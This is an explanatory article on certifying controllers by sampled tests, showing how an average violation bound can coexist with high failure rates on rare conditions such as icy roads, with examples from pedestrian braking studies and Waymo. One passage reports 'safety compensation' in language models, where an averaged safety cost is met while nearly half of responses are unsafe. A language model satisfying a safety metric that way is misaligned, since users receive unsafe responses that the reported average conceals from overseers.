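# Average violation bounds and high failure rates in particular operating conditions

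## What a violation bound from sampled tests says

A controller is the part of a machine that computes its next action, such as how hard a car brakes or where a walking robot puts its foot. Engineers often cannot prove that a controller keeps to its safety limits, either because they have no exact model of the machine or because the controller is a neural network too large to analyse. Instead, they test it in randomly chosen situations and count the runs that break a safety constraint, which are called violations or failures. From this count they derive a certificate, which is a statement such as "this controller breaks the constraint in at most 1% of cases, with 99.9% confidence".

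The situations usually mix many operating conditions, which are describable circumstances such as ice, a heavy load or a steep slope. The 1% bound applies to the average over this mix. If ice is a small enough part of the mix, the certificate can be true, with no statistical mistake, even if the controller often fails on ice.

### Two probabilities, ε and β

Suppose testers evaluate a car's braking controller in simulation. Each test is one emergency stop on a road that is dry with probability 0.90, wet with rain with probability 0.09 and icy with probability 0.01. A stop longer than the permitted distance is a violation. The average violation probability, V, is the chance of a violation when the surface and everything else that varies are drawn from this distribution. V is fixed for a given controller, but the testers do not know it.

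The certificate is the claim that V is at most ε, with confidence 1 − β. The violation level ε applies to future stops. If ε is 0.01 and the claim is true, then in the long run at most one stop in a hundred will be too long. The confidence parameter β is the chance, over the random draw of the test samples, that the claim is false.

Suppose a thousand teams each have a controller whose true failure rate is slightly above 1% of stops. Each team runs its own 688 random stops and certifies its controller if none fail. About one team will see no failures and issue a false certificate. That team did nothing wrong and could not detect the error from its own data, because its sample happened to be unrepresentative. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, explain β in terms of such unrepresentative samples, and note that with enough bad luck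 one could even draw the same sample every time.

Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, match β to "probably" and ε to "approximately" in the learning-theory phrase "probably approximately correct". β differs from the probability that a certified controller is bad, which also depends on how many of the submitted controllers are bad. If a factory submits only bad controllers, every certificate it obtains is false, however small β is.

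### A controller that passes every test

The number 688 comes from a short argument. Suppose V is greater than ε. Each run then goes well with probability less than 1 − ε, and N independent runs all go well with probability less than (1 − ε)^N. To keep the chance of a false certificate down to β, the testers need

(1 − ε)^N ≤ β, that is, N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001 the right-hand side is 687.3, so N = 688.

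N is much more sensitive to ε than to β. Cutting β a thousandfold, to one in a million, raises N from 688 to 1,375, while cutting ε only tenfold, to 0.001, raises it from 688 to 6,905. Higher confidence requires relatively few extra tests because N grows only with the logarithm of 1/β, whereas it grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε. Papers in the field therefore choose tiny values of β without much discussion, and nearly all the practical argument is about ε.

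The argument holds only if the runs are independent and the controller does not depend on them. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a procedure for testing learned controllers that a vendor supplies as sealed software, resets the simulator to a fresh random state before every run so that nothing carries over. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) uses one set of simulated scenarios to design the controller and another to validate it. With a simulator, producing the second set takes only computing time. Independence is harder to get on a real machine. Samari and colleagues note that each sample should come from a separate run of the system, which can be slow, costly and disruptive.

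### When some runs fail

A clean record is not essential. If k of the N runs fail, the testers ask how likely it would be to see k failures or fewer from a controller with V exactly equal to ε. That probability is a sum of binomial terms,

Σ C(N,i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i), for i from 0 to k,

where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. If the sum is at most β, the certificate stands. With k = 0 it is just (1 − ε)^N again. The same test has another form, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which is the failure rate at which a count this low would have probability exactly β. *Available Guardrails* (2026) spells out the equivalence: the upper bound is at most ε exactly when the binomial sum at ε is at most β.

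At ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001, one failure raises the required number of runs from 688 to 920. For a much looser target, a 5% limit at 90% confidence, GS and colleagues report that 45 runs are enough with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 306 with ten. Ten failures in 306 runs is an observed rate of 3.3%, so the observed rate must be well below the limit. In one of their experiments, a controller for a simulated car failed in 460 of 10,000 runs, or 4.6%. A run counted as failed if the car missed its goal or exceeded its safety budget. The upper bound was 5.1%, so the controller was rejected. With a single noise level, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the controller would have passed, but GS and colleagues had split their 10% allowance for error across nine noise levels.

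They also warn against the usual normal approximation, which is inaccurate when failure rates are near zero. When testers observe no failures, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the tests had proved that the controller never fails.

The testers should also fix N before they start. Suppose a team plans 688 runs, sees one failure, and continues to 920 to try to pass under the rule for one failure. This gives the team two chances to pass, so a controller with V = 0.01 passes with probability about 0.0017, above the intended limit of 0.001.

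### Designs chosen from the samples

So far we have assumed that the controller was fixed before the samples were drawn. Engineers often want to use the samples to choose the design. In that case, finding no violations on those samples proves little, because they chose the design to avoid violations on them.

The scenario program handles this case. It is an optimisation problem that looks for the cheapest design satisfying the constraint in every one of N sampled cases. The theory is mostly the work of Giuseppe Calafiore, Marco Campi and Simone Garatti. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, showed that with d design variables the violation probability of the resulting design is at most d/(N + 1) on average over draws of the samples. From this they derived a sufficient sample size of d/(εβ) − 1. For a single variable at ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001 that is 99,999 samples, a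 long way from 688. Calafiore and Campi (2006), in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design*, brought the method to control problems that are hard to solve for every possible case at once. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, then found the bound that everyone now uses. The design satisfies V ≤ ε with confidence 1 − β if

Σ C(N,i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, for i from 0 to d − 1.

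With d = 1, this is the zero-failure formula. In general, choosing a design with d variables requires as many samples as testing a fixed controller with d − 1 failures allowed.

The bound depends on d because only a few samples determine the solution. A support constraint is a sampled constraint whose removal would change the solution, and a convex problem has at most d of them. Convex here means that any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. The other N − d samples had no influence on the design, so they work like fresh tests of it, and a design with V above ε passes them all with probability at most (1 − ε)^(N−d). Any d of the N samples could be the ones that matter, so the bound multiplies this probability by C(N,d), the number of ways to choose them.

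That gives a valid but crude bound. Campi and Garatti's example is finding the narrowest strip that contains 1,650 random points in the plane, a problem with three design variables (slope, height and half-width). The crude bound on the chance that the strip misses more than 1% of the distribution is 48.4, which is useless as a probability. The exact value is about 0.00001. They got it by showing that when every problem has exactly d support constraints, a solution built from only d samples has violation probability at most α with probability α^d, whatever the problem is about. Integrating over α gives the binomial sum. For convex problems with fewer support constraints, the sum is still a valid upper bound.

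Instead of solving the inequality for N, engineers can use the rule N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d), which Campi and colleagues recommend. Their worked example is a noise-reducing compensator with three variables, for which the rule requires 5,206 samples at ε = 0.01 and β = 10^−10.

Requiring convexity is restrictive because most neural networks are not convex in their weights. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) gets around this by first training a neural certificate and controller by any convenient method, then solving a linear scenario program for some of the parameters. The alternative is to design the controller on one batch of samples and test it on a fresh batch, which doesn't require convexity. Calafiore and Campi suggested such a check in 2005, using Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an average. This inequality requires more samples than necessary when failures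 are rare. Estimating V to within 0.01 at β = 0.001 takes 38,005 samples.

### The distribution behind the samples

Every bound above depends on a probability distribution P that the formulas do not show. Calafiore and Campi describe P as playing a double role, because the samples are drawn from it and V is the probability of violation under it. In the braking example, P is 90% dry-road stops, 9% stops in rain and 1% stops on ice. A certificate from 688 clean runs bounds the violation probability over that whole mixture, and only about seven of those runs would have been on ice.

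Authors often call these bounds "distribution-free" because the formula for N is the same for every P, so the testers need not know P. The term can be misleading, because a certificate obtained under one P may not hold under another. If the car moves to a place where a fifth of the stops are on ice, V has a different value, and the old certificate does not cover that value.

P can also reflect something other than how often cases occur. Campi and colleagues allow it to express the relative importance that the designer attaches to different cases, so a tester may give ice more weight than its frequency would give it. Sometimes P comes from the machine's own records. In *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026) build their scenarios by drawing uniformly from a store of the controller's past prediction errors, so P is the distribution of errors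 in that store. Their adaptive version keeps adding to the store during operation, partly because the errors change with the operating point.

An optimiser can make the dependence on P much worse than it looks. Calafiore and Campi give an extreme example in which the constraint is harsh on a set of cases with probability one in a million and mild everywhere else. The minimum objective value is 1,000,000 if the design must satisfy the constraint in every case. It drops to 0 if the designer accepts any violation level above one in a million, but the resulting design violates the constraint in every one of the harsh cases. Calafiore and Campi present this as a benefit of the method because ignoring a tiny "bad set" greatly improves performance. It is a benefit for many problems, but whether it is acceptable depends on which cases are in the bad set.

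### Two meanings of "conditional"

In the literature on these bounds, "conditional" means conditional on the data, not on an operating condition such as ice. After solving a scenario program, an engineer can count the support constraints. This number, called the complexity of the solution, is often well below d. Picallo and Dörfler (2019), in *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization*, give an example with 30 variables in which a single sample always determines the solution. At ε = 0.05 and β = 0.001, the binomial formula requires nearly 1,000 samples with d = 30, but would require 135 with 1 in place of 30.

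That substitution is valid when the complexity is certain to be 1, but not whenever one happens to observe a low complexity. *On Conditional Risk Assessments in Scenario Optimization* (Garatti and Campi, 2023) proves this with a counterexample in which 90% of constraints are of one type and 10% of another, and the engineer draws 20. The solution has a complexity of 1, meaning one support constraint, only if at most one of the 20 draws is of the common type. In that case the solution violates at least 90% of all constraints, so V is at least 0.9. The ordinary bound still holds because the probability of drawing so few constraints of the common type is about 1.8 × 10^−18.

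Without further assumptions, no useful guarantee holds given the observed complexity. One option, used by Picallo and Dörfler, is a bound in which ε depends on the observed complexity while β remains a probability over all possible draws. The other, used by Garatti and Campi, is to add a prior, a starting belief about how complexity is distributed. They show that this prior can be very weak. In the 20-sample example, suppose the engineer assigns a probability of only one in ten million to all constraints being of the rarer type, in which case the complexity is always 1. Observing a complexity of 1 then makes that possibility overwhelmingly likely, and the resulting bound is almost the same as if the engineer had believed it from the start.

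The other sense of "conditional" concerns the operating condition. We can divide the operating conditions into regions, such as "all icy roads", that are defined without reference to whether the controller failed. The conditional violation probability V_k is the chance of a violation given that the operating condition lies in region k. This is the sense that matters for a car on ice. It is close to the sense used in conformal prediction, a method for putting guaranteed error margins on predictions, where researchers contrast conditional with marginal coverage.

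Garatti and Campi's difficulty, that the sampled tests may be an unlucky draw, goes away with enough data, because unlimited testing would determine V exactly. Even then, V would not determine V_k for ice. It would only show that V_k is at most V divided by the share of ice in the mix.

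## How a small average can contain a high failure rate

This limit on V_k comes from writing V as a weighted sum. Suppose there are K regions and each operating condition belongs to exactly one of them. The weight of region k, written π_k, is the probability that a randomly drawn test falls in that region. Every violation happens in exactly one region, so the probabilities add up:

V = π_1 V_1 + π_2 V_2 + … + π_K V_K = Σ π_k V_k.

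The same sum turns up in quite different kinds of testing. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, use it for automated vehicles. Their regions are types of traffic scenario, weighted by how often a vehicle meets them. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, use it for AI agents that read hazard statements from a chemicals database. Their weakest agent made no errors in 20 runs on substances with a single hazard statement, but failed 30 of 70 runs on substances with several. With the weights they chose, 0.2 and 0.8, these rates average 34%. If the weights were the other way round, the same agent would average under 9%. (The rates are rough, because the runs covered only nine substances, each tried ten times.)

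### The ceiling on a region's failure rate

No term in the sum can be negative, so π_k V_k is at most V. Dividing by π_k, and remembering that a probability cannot exceed 1, gives

V_k ≤ min(1, V/π_k).

V_k equals V/π_k when every violation happens in region k, so V/π_k is the tightest upper bound on V_k that can be derived from V and π_k alone.

Testers normally know only that V is at most ε, so their ceiling on the failure rate in region k is ε/π_k. With a 1% limit, a region that makes up half of the mix can have a failure rate of at most 2%, and one that makes up a tenth can have at most 10%. When π_k is ε or less, the ceiling is 1, so the certificate doesn't rule out the controller failing every time in that region.

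*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) proves the same inequality for prediction intervals. Its example is a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients on average but never for patients under 25. The inequality allows this only if patients under 25 are at most 5% of the total.

They also use the inequality in reverse. To guarantee a failure rate of at most α in every region of weight δ or more, it is enough to keep the average at or below αδ, but this takes many runs. If ice has a weight of 0.01, keeping the failure rate on ice below 1% this way means certifying V ≤ 0.0001, which takes 69,075 clean runs at β = 0.001. About 690 of those would be on ice, roughly as many as a direct test on ice would need.

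The ceiling depends on the terms being non-negative, but some safety measures can be negative. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) examines language models trained to keep an average cost score at or below zero, where a response is safe if its own score is zero or less. If one response scores −10 and another scores 5, the average is −2.5 and the model meets the limit, although the second response is unsafe. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation". In one of their experiments, the average was already within the limit while nearly half of the responses were unsafe. To prevent this, they count every negative score as zero. Violation probabilities already work this way, since a run without a violation counts as 0 however good it was, so it can lower the average but can't cancel out a failure.

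### The three-surface example

Suppose the braking controller fails in 0.1% of stops on dry road, 0.5% in rain and 40% on ice.

| Surface | Weight | Failure rate | Contribution to V | Share of all failures | Highest rate possible if V ≤ 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 0.90 | 0.1% | 0.090% | 17% | 1.1% |
| Rain | 0.09 | 0.5% | 0.045% | 8% | 11.1% |
| Ice | 0.01 | 40% | 0.400% | 75% | 100% |
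| All stops | 1.00 | | 0.535% | 100% | 1% |

V is 0.535%, which is below a 1% limit, but the controller fails in 40% of stops on ice. Those failures make up about three quarters of the total, although only 1% of stops are on ice.

V also responds weakly to changes on ice. The failure rate there could rise from 40% to 86.5% before V reached 1%. On dry road, a rise from 0.1% to about 0.62% would also bring V to 1%. A team that watches only V would notice a small increase in braking failures on dry road sooner than a much larger increase on ice.

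Suppose the testers run 5,000 random stops. On average, 4,500 are on dry road, with 4 or 5 failures; 450 are in rain, with about 2; and 50 are on ice, with 20. A typical test has 27 failures, 20 of them on ice. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) upper bound at β = 0.001 is then 0.94%, so the testers can certify with 99.9% confidence that V is at most 1%. They could certify this with up to 29 failures, so this controller would pass about 70% of the time.

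If the testers recorded the surface for each run, they can count the failures on ice separately and also state, with 99.9% confidence, that the controller fails in more than 20% of stops on ice. If the failure rate on ice were 20% or lower, the chance of seeing 20 or more failures in 50 icy runs would be below 0.001. This is consistent with the first statement, which used the same data without separating the runs by surface.

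A smaller test with no failures allowed would probably reject this controller, which would fail about 3.7 times in 688 runs on average and have only a 2.5% chance of passing. This is because the test is stricter than its nominal limit for any controller with V near 1%, regardless of how the failures are distributed across surfaces. A controller that failed in 0.535% of stops on every surface would have the same chance of passing.

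### Regions that the tests miss

A region with a small enough weight may not appear in the tests at all. The chance that N independent runs all miss a region of weight π is (1 − π)^N, which is about 0.25 for π = 0.002 and N = 688. A controller that always fails in such a region and never fails elsewhere therefore has about a one-in-four chance of passing all 688 tests. The resulting certificate would be true, since V is 0.2%.

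This is the same expression as in the zero-failure bound, with π in place of ε. With 688 runs, the chance of missing a region of weight 0.01 is about 0.001. For a region of weight 0.002, testers need 3,451 runs to make the chance that small.

*Local Violation Certification for Linear Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026), which deals with systems that feed a prediction into an optimiser, compares a system that never fails with one that fails with probability ν. If every sample misses the failures, the two systems produce identical data, and no statistical method can tell them apart. Detecting a violation rate of ν therefore takes on the order of 1/ν samples. The paper also points out that the first few failures found are too few to show what the failing cases have in common.

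*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) treats the question of whether testers have seen every type of driving scenario as a coupon collector's problem, named after someone who buys packets until they own every card in a set. When the types have unequal probabilities, the rarest one largely determines how many runs it takes to see them all. In the three-surface example, seeing all three surfaces takes 101 runs on average, and seeing ice takes 100. For longer lists of traffic scenarios, *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) describes a simulation method that repeats the random draws many times to find how many samples are needed to see every category with the desired certainty.

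This calculation covers only categories already listed, and Hauer and colleagues note that a new type of scenario can always turn up in the real world. Seeing a category once is also weak evidence about its failure rate, because the first icy stop in the three-surface example goes well 60% of the time.

Engineers often repair the faults they find in testing, so testing changes which failures remain. Zhao and colleagues consider a vehicle whose failures all come from one set of scenarios with total probability q. If any of t random tests hits this set, the engineers fix the fault completely; otherwise it stays. The expected failure probability after testing is then q(1 − q)^t. For t = 688, it is about 0.00001 when q is 1%, because the tests nearly always find the fault. It rises to about 0.0005 when q is 0.2%. When q is 0.01%, it is about 0.00009, because the fault usually survives but rarely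 causes a failure. The expected failure probability is highest when q = 1/(t + 1), here about 0.15%, which means the fault would show up about once in t tests.

Zhao and colleagues also compare random testing with a plan that splits the tests equally among n regions. If all the failures lie in one region, the equal split is better at finding them when that region's weight is well below 1/n, as it is for ice. Random testing is better when the weight is well above 1/n, because the equal split puts most of its tests in other regions.

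### How optimisation puts failures in rare conditions

So far the high failure rate on ice has been an assumption, but the design process can produce one. In Calafiore and Campi's example, the cheapest design failed in all of the one-in-a-million harsh cases. The same can happen in conditions as common as ice.

Suppose that the designer has to choose a safety margin x, such as extra following distance, and that larger margins cost more. For simplicity there are only two surfaces. Dry road has weight 0.99 and needs x ≥ 1, while ice has weight 0.01 and needs x ≥ 5. Then

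- V = 1 if x is below 1,
- V = 0.01 if x is at least 1 but below 5,
- V = 0 if x is 5 or more.

Under a limit of V ≤ 1%, the cheapest permitted choice is x = 1, which never fails on dry road but always fails on ice. Raising the margin to 3 or 4 would cost more without preventing any failures. Lowering the limit to 0.9% would raise the cheapest permitted choice to x = 5.

The optimiser's solution meets the designer's specification, which allows an overall failure probability of 1%. It allocates that 1% to the most demanding conditions, where each unit of failure probability saves the most money. If those conditions form a recognisable region, such as ice, all the failures occur there.

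Cordiano, Jafarian and De Schutter (2025) make this choice explicit in *Uncertainty Partitioning with Probabilistic Feasibility and Performance Guarantees for Chance-Constrained Optimization*. They divide the uncertain quantities into regions and estimate the weight of each from samples. The optimiser then selects regions with a total weight of at least 1 − ε and can ignore the rest. Within the selected regions, the design must satisfy the constraint for every possible value. To allow for errors in the estimated weights, they replace ε with a slightly smaller number. In the margin example, this would protect ice, whose weight is exactly at the limit, but not a region with half that weight. One advantage of the method is that the designer can see which regions have no guaranteed protection.

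### Plain scenario programs and discarded samples

A plain scenario program must satisfy the constraint for every sample, so in the margin example a single icy sample forces x up to 5. With 688 samples, the chance of drawing no ice is about 0.001, and the program almost always returns the design that works on both surfaces. The certificate still guarantees only V ≤ 1%. The protection on ice comes from enforcing the constraint at every sample, and it disappears for regions that the samples miss. If ice had a weight of 0.002, the samples would include no ice about a quarter of the time, and the program would then return x = 1.

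A smaller ε makes the sample more likely to include rare regions, but it requires more samples. Choi, Deo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization*, calculate that ε = 0.1% at 95% confidence requires 7,992 sampled constraints even with a single design variable. (They use a simplified rule; the exact binomial formula gives 2,995.) They regard such numbers as prohibitive for large systems or for controllers that must solve the problem in real time. However, samples this large protect rare regions, since the chance that all 7,992 miss a region of weight 0.002 is about one in nine million. Choi and colleagues use fewer samples by rescaling the design variables, under assumptions about how the tails of the distribution decay. The margin example, with its two separate surfaces, does not meet these assumptions, and a sample of only dry-road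 stops would not show that ice needs a margin of 5.

Many engineers see the strictness of the plain program as a defect, because they pay for more safety than they asked for. Campi and Garatti (2010), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, therefore let the designer remove k of the N samples and satisfy only the rest. The resulting design has V ≤ ε with confidence 1 − β if

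C(k+d−1, k) Σ C(N,i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, for i from 0 to k + d − 1,

where d is again the number of design variables. The rule for choosing which samples to remove can be anything, as long as the final design violates all of the removed ones. This condition reflects the purpose of the exercise, which is to remove the samples that stand in the way of a cheaper design. As Picallo and Dörfler put it, discarding allows designers to "get rid of outlier scenarios" that would restrict the design too much.

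Campi and Garatti illustrate the method with a problem much like the margin example. The required margin is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the limit on V is 20%. The ideal solution is x = 0.8, which fails in the most demanding fifth of cases. With 15 samples and none removed, V is usually far below the limit and averages about 6%. With 552 samples and the 93 largest removed, V averages 17%, but the chance of exceeding 20% is still about 3.5%. The second design usually has a smaller margin, and all of the additional failures are in the most demanding cases.

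Whether discarding samples removes a whole region depends on the region's weight. In the margin example, with one design variable, 5,000 samples, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001, the formula permits the designer to discard 29 samples. Assume that the required margins vary slightly around 1 and 5, so that no two samples tie. If ice has a weight of 0.01, about 50 samples are icy. Discarding 29 of them leaves about 21, and x stays near 5. Although x = 1 is within the limit, the method almost never selects it, because the samples can't establish with enough confidence that V is no higher than 1%.

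If ice has half that weight, 0.005, an average of about 25 of the 5,000 samples are icy, and the chance that 29 or fewer are icy is about 82%. When 29 or fewer are icy, the designer can discard them all and choose a margin near 1. The plain program would almost certainly give a margin near 5 from the same 5,000 samples. Collecting more data makes it more likely that the designer can discard every icy sample, because Campi and Garatti show that the permitted fraction k/N approaches ε as N grows. With enough samples, the designer can almost always discard every sample from any region whose weight is below ε.

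Removing data points can improve the result enough to be tempting. Another of Campi and Garatti's examples fits the narrowest curved strip around 2,000 data points. Removing 90 of them cuts the width from 6.08 to 2.06, while the certified bound on V rises from 1.7% to 9.7%. The procedure selects points only by how much they widen the strip, so a designer would have to check separately whether the 90 points shared some condition.

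In the later paper *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints*, Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos solve a sequence of problems and remove the samples that determine the solution at each stage. In one dimension, they remove the largest sample, then the next largest, and so on. They show that the factor C(k+d−1, k) is unnecessary for this scheme. With several design variables, the designer can therefore discard more samples for the same ε and β, including more of the samples from a rare region.

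Cannon (2017), in *Chance-constrained optimization with tight confidence bounds*, objects on statistical grounds to removing the most inconvenient samples, because the resulting solutions can perform poorly on new cases. Cannon instead solves the program on random subsets of the samples and counts violations on the remainder, which avoids deliberately picking out icy samples. However, if ice has a weight of 0.005, a random subset of 100 samples contains no ice 61% of the time, and the solution is then again a margin near 1. Cannon also aims for a violation probability close to ε, reasoning that the designer has chosen ε as the right compromise. A design that works on both surfaces, with V near zero, would therefore count as too cautious.

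### When the weights shift

A high failure rate in a rare region has little effect on V only for as long as the region stays rare. Suppose that the car in the three-surface example moves somewhere colder, where ice makes up 5% of stops and dry road 86%. Rain stays at 9%, and the controller behaves on each surface exactly as before. Then

V = 0.86 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02131.

The average violation probability V is now 2.13%, four times its earlier value and more than twice the limit. Each percentage point of stops that moves from dry road to ice adds about 0.4 percentage points to V, so V passes 1% when ice reaches about 2.2% of stops. If all the stops on ice were on dry road instead, V would be 0.14%. The failure rate on ice is 40% in all these cases.

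The old certificate and the change in weights are enough to bound the new average. If no region's weight grows by more than a factor r, the new V is at most r times the old one. Here r is 5, because ice's weight grows fivefold, so a certificate of V ≤ 1% becomes V ≤ 5%. This assumes that the mix of conditions within each region stays the same. If a region that had no weight in the original tests gains some, r is infinite, and the old certificate gives no information about that region.

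Weights do change in practice. Zhao and colleagues mention new roads and roadworks as reasons the distribution of driving scenarios drifts, and they list tracking this drift as an unsolved problem for automated vehicles. Even without drift, the weights are usually estimates, and Tunctürk and colleagues recommend giving each one as a range. If m of M logged cases fall in a region, the range runs from m/(M + s) to (m + s)/(M + s), where s sets how much prior ignorance counts. With s = 2 and a log of 100 stops, one of them icy, the weight of ice lies between 1.0% and 2.9%. If the weight of dry road changes to compensate, V lies between 0.53% and 1.3%, so it is unclear whether the controller meets the 1% limit. The effect was milder in Tunctürk and colleagues' own experiment. When they let the weight of the easier region vary between 0.05 and 0.35 instead of fixing it at 0.20, the range for the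 failure probability of a three-agent system grew from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points wide.

*Available Guardrails* reports measurements from software that answers user requests and can decline when unsure. Requests outside the software's scope made up 6.25% of the data used for evaluation but 18.18% of the official test set. When their share reached 30%, the proportion of given answers that were correct fell to 75.3% under the old rule for when to answer. Adjusting the rule for the new mix of requests brought this back to 93.5%, but the software then answered only 45.5% of requests.

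That correction works because only the weights had changed. If the failure rate within a region changes, for example because worn tyres grip ice less well, the weights don't reflect the change, so adjusting for them doesn't help. Only new results from that region can reveal the change, and they arrive slowly. In the *Available Guardrails* experiments, a monitor with 2,000 probes detected a 2.5% shift of this kind only 11.3% of the time.

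## Recorded cases of good averages and poor results in particular conditions

Splitting an average by region, as in V = Σ π_k V_k, requires the weight π_k and failure rate V_k of every region. Records from public roads rarely contain both. Studies of automatic braking for pedestrians break crash rates down by lighting and speed, but only relative to similar cars without the system. Waymo's robotaxis have a good overall crash record and a documented problem with stopped school buses, but the public documents don't give the number of buses the cars encountered. Simulated tests of walking robots provide all the weights and failure rates, but the experimenters chose the mix of conditions.

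### Automatic braking for pedestrians

Pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB) warns a driver who is about to hit a pedestrian and brakes if necessary. In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, Cicchino (2022) measured its effect on real crashes for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. The study covered nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes involving cars from model years 2017 to 2020. AEB was optional on these models, so Cicchino could compare identical cars with and without it.

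One of the study's two methods compared pedestrian crashes per insured vehicle year. According to an IIHS petition from that year (IIHS, 2022), this comparison controlled for the driver's age and gender, the state, the calendar year and headlight quality.

The other method, quasi-induced exposure, uses crashes of a type that AEB cannot affect as a stand-in for how often each car came near a pedestrian, which nobody knows. If cars without AEB have 100 pedestrian crashes for every 100 crashes of that other type, and cars with AEB have 73, the estimated reduction is 27%.

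Across the two methods, cars with AEB had 25% to 27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 29% to 30% fewer pedestrian injury crashes. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) also gives results by lighting, speed limit and the car's movement, but these details were available for only about 650 of the crashes. In this subset, AEB reduced the odds of a pedestrian crash by 32% in daylight and by 33% under artificial light at dawn, dusk or night, but made no difference in the dark without streetlights. The reduction was 32% at speed limits of 25 mph or less and 34% at limits of 30 to 35 mph. There was no reduction at limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning.

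These figures are relative reductions, not violation probabilities. For a braking system, a violation probability would be roughly the chance of hitting a person who steps into the car's path. A 27% reduction doesn't measure that chance, because drivers brake for most pedestrians themselves and the study counts only the crashes that remain.

In an average of relative reductions, each condition is weighted by its share of the crashes that cars *without* the system have, not by its share of driving. If we take the published figures at face value, with a reduction of about 32.5% wherever there is light and none elsewhere, unlit darkness would need a weight of about 17% to bring the overall figure down to 27%. This is only a rough check, since the overall figure comes from more than twice as many crashes as the lighting figures. Weighting by deaths would give a different result because about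 three quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night, so the 27% can't be read as a 27% cut in deaths. Cicchino concludes that AEB has to work in the dark and at high speed to reduce deaths by much.

IIHS's announcement states that AEB made "no difference" to crash risk on unlit roads, while the paper's abstract says only that there was no evidence of an effect. The abstract's wording is safer because the number of crashes in the dark was small. Suppose there were 100 of them, 50 involving cars with AEB and 50 involving cars without it, and both groups drove equally far. The best estimate would be no effect, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 32% fewer crashes to 48% more. A benefit as large as the one in daylight would be at the edge of that interval, and a true reduction of a fifth would usually go undetected.

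Track tests are evidence of a real weakness in the dark. IIHS ran eight small SUVs through its standard pedestrian test in full darkness. Among the seven that didn't rely on radar alone, performance generally fell enough to move a car from the top rating, "superior", to "advanced" with high beams and to "basic" with low beams. The radar-only car did equally well in light and darkness, but it was the worst of the eight in daylight. IIHS then began work on a night test for its ratings.

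Three years later, Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three 2023 SUVs on a dark track. Each car approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h while an adult mannequin crossed. They varied the side the mannequin crossed from, the street lighting (none, 10 lux or 20 lux) and the mannequin's clothing (black, white, black under a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints). Two further conditions used high beams. They ran up to three trials of each of the 26 conditions in all.

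The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of 167 trials, but no single car's rate was close to that average. The Subaru Forester hit it in 2% of its trials, the Honda CR-V in 84% and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. Results for a single car also varied a lot with the conditions. With low beams and the mannequin in black, the Mazda cut its speed by about 30% without street lighting, by 31% at 10 lux and by 84% at 20 lux. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the mannequin in reflective strips. Kidd and Spivey find this worrying because road workers and emergency crews wear clothing with similar features.

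Unlike the crash study, these trials measure how often a car fails in a given condition. But the 59% is not a collision rate for real roads at night, because the test plan set the mix of lighting and clothing. Testers stopped running a condition after two clear successes or two clear failures in a row, so conditions with erratic results got more trials, which also changed the mix. The figure for any one condition is very uncertain. A car that avoids the mannequin three times out of three could still, at 95% confidence, have a collision rate of up to 63%. Because there were so few vehicles, Kidd and Spivey reported only descriptive figures, without significance tests.

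### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes a running comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 crashes instead of the 58 expected at the human rate. For crashes with any injury, the reduction is 82%. Waymo adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and adjusts the any-injury figure for unreported crashes.

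Waymo's record is less even when the company splits it by type of crash. Its cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 expected from human drivers, a reduction of 96%. They were in 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, against 169 expected, a reduction of 48%. The counts include crashes regardless of fault, so a Waymo car hit from behind while waiting at a light counts the same as one that runs into the vehicle ahead.

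None of these figures measures how Waymo cars behave when a school bus stops to let children on or off. Texas law, for example, requires drivers to stop and stay stopped while the bus shows its stop signals. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front and along its side, close to children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in October. In the opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency noted that Waymo's system was covering about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had probably happened.

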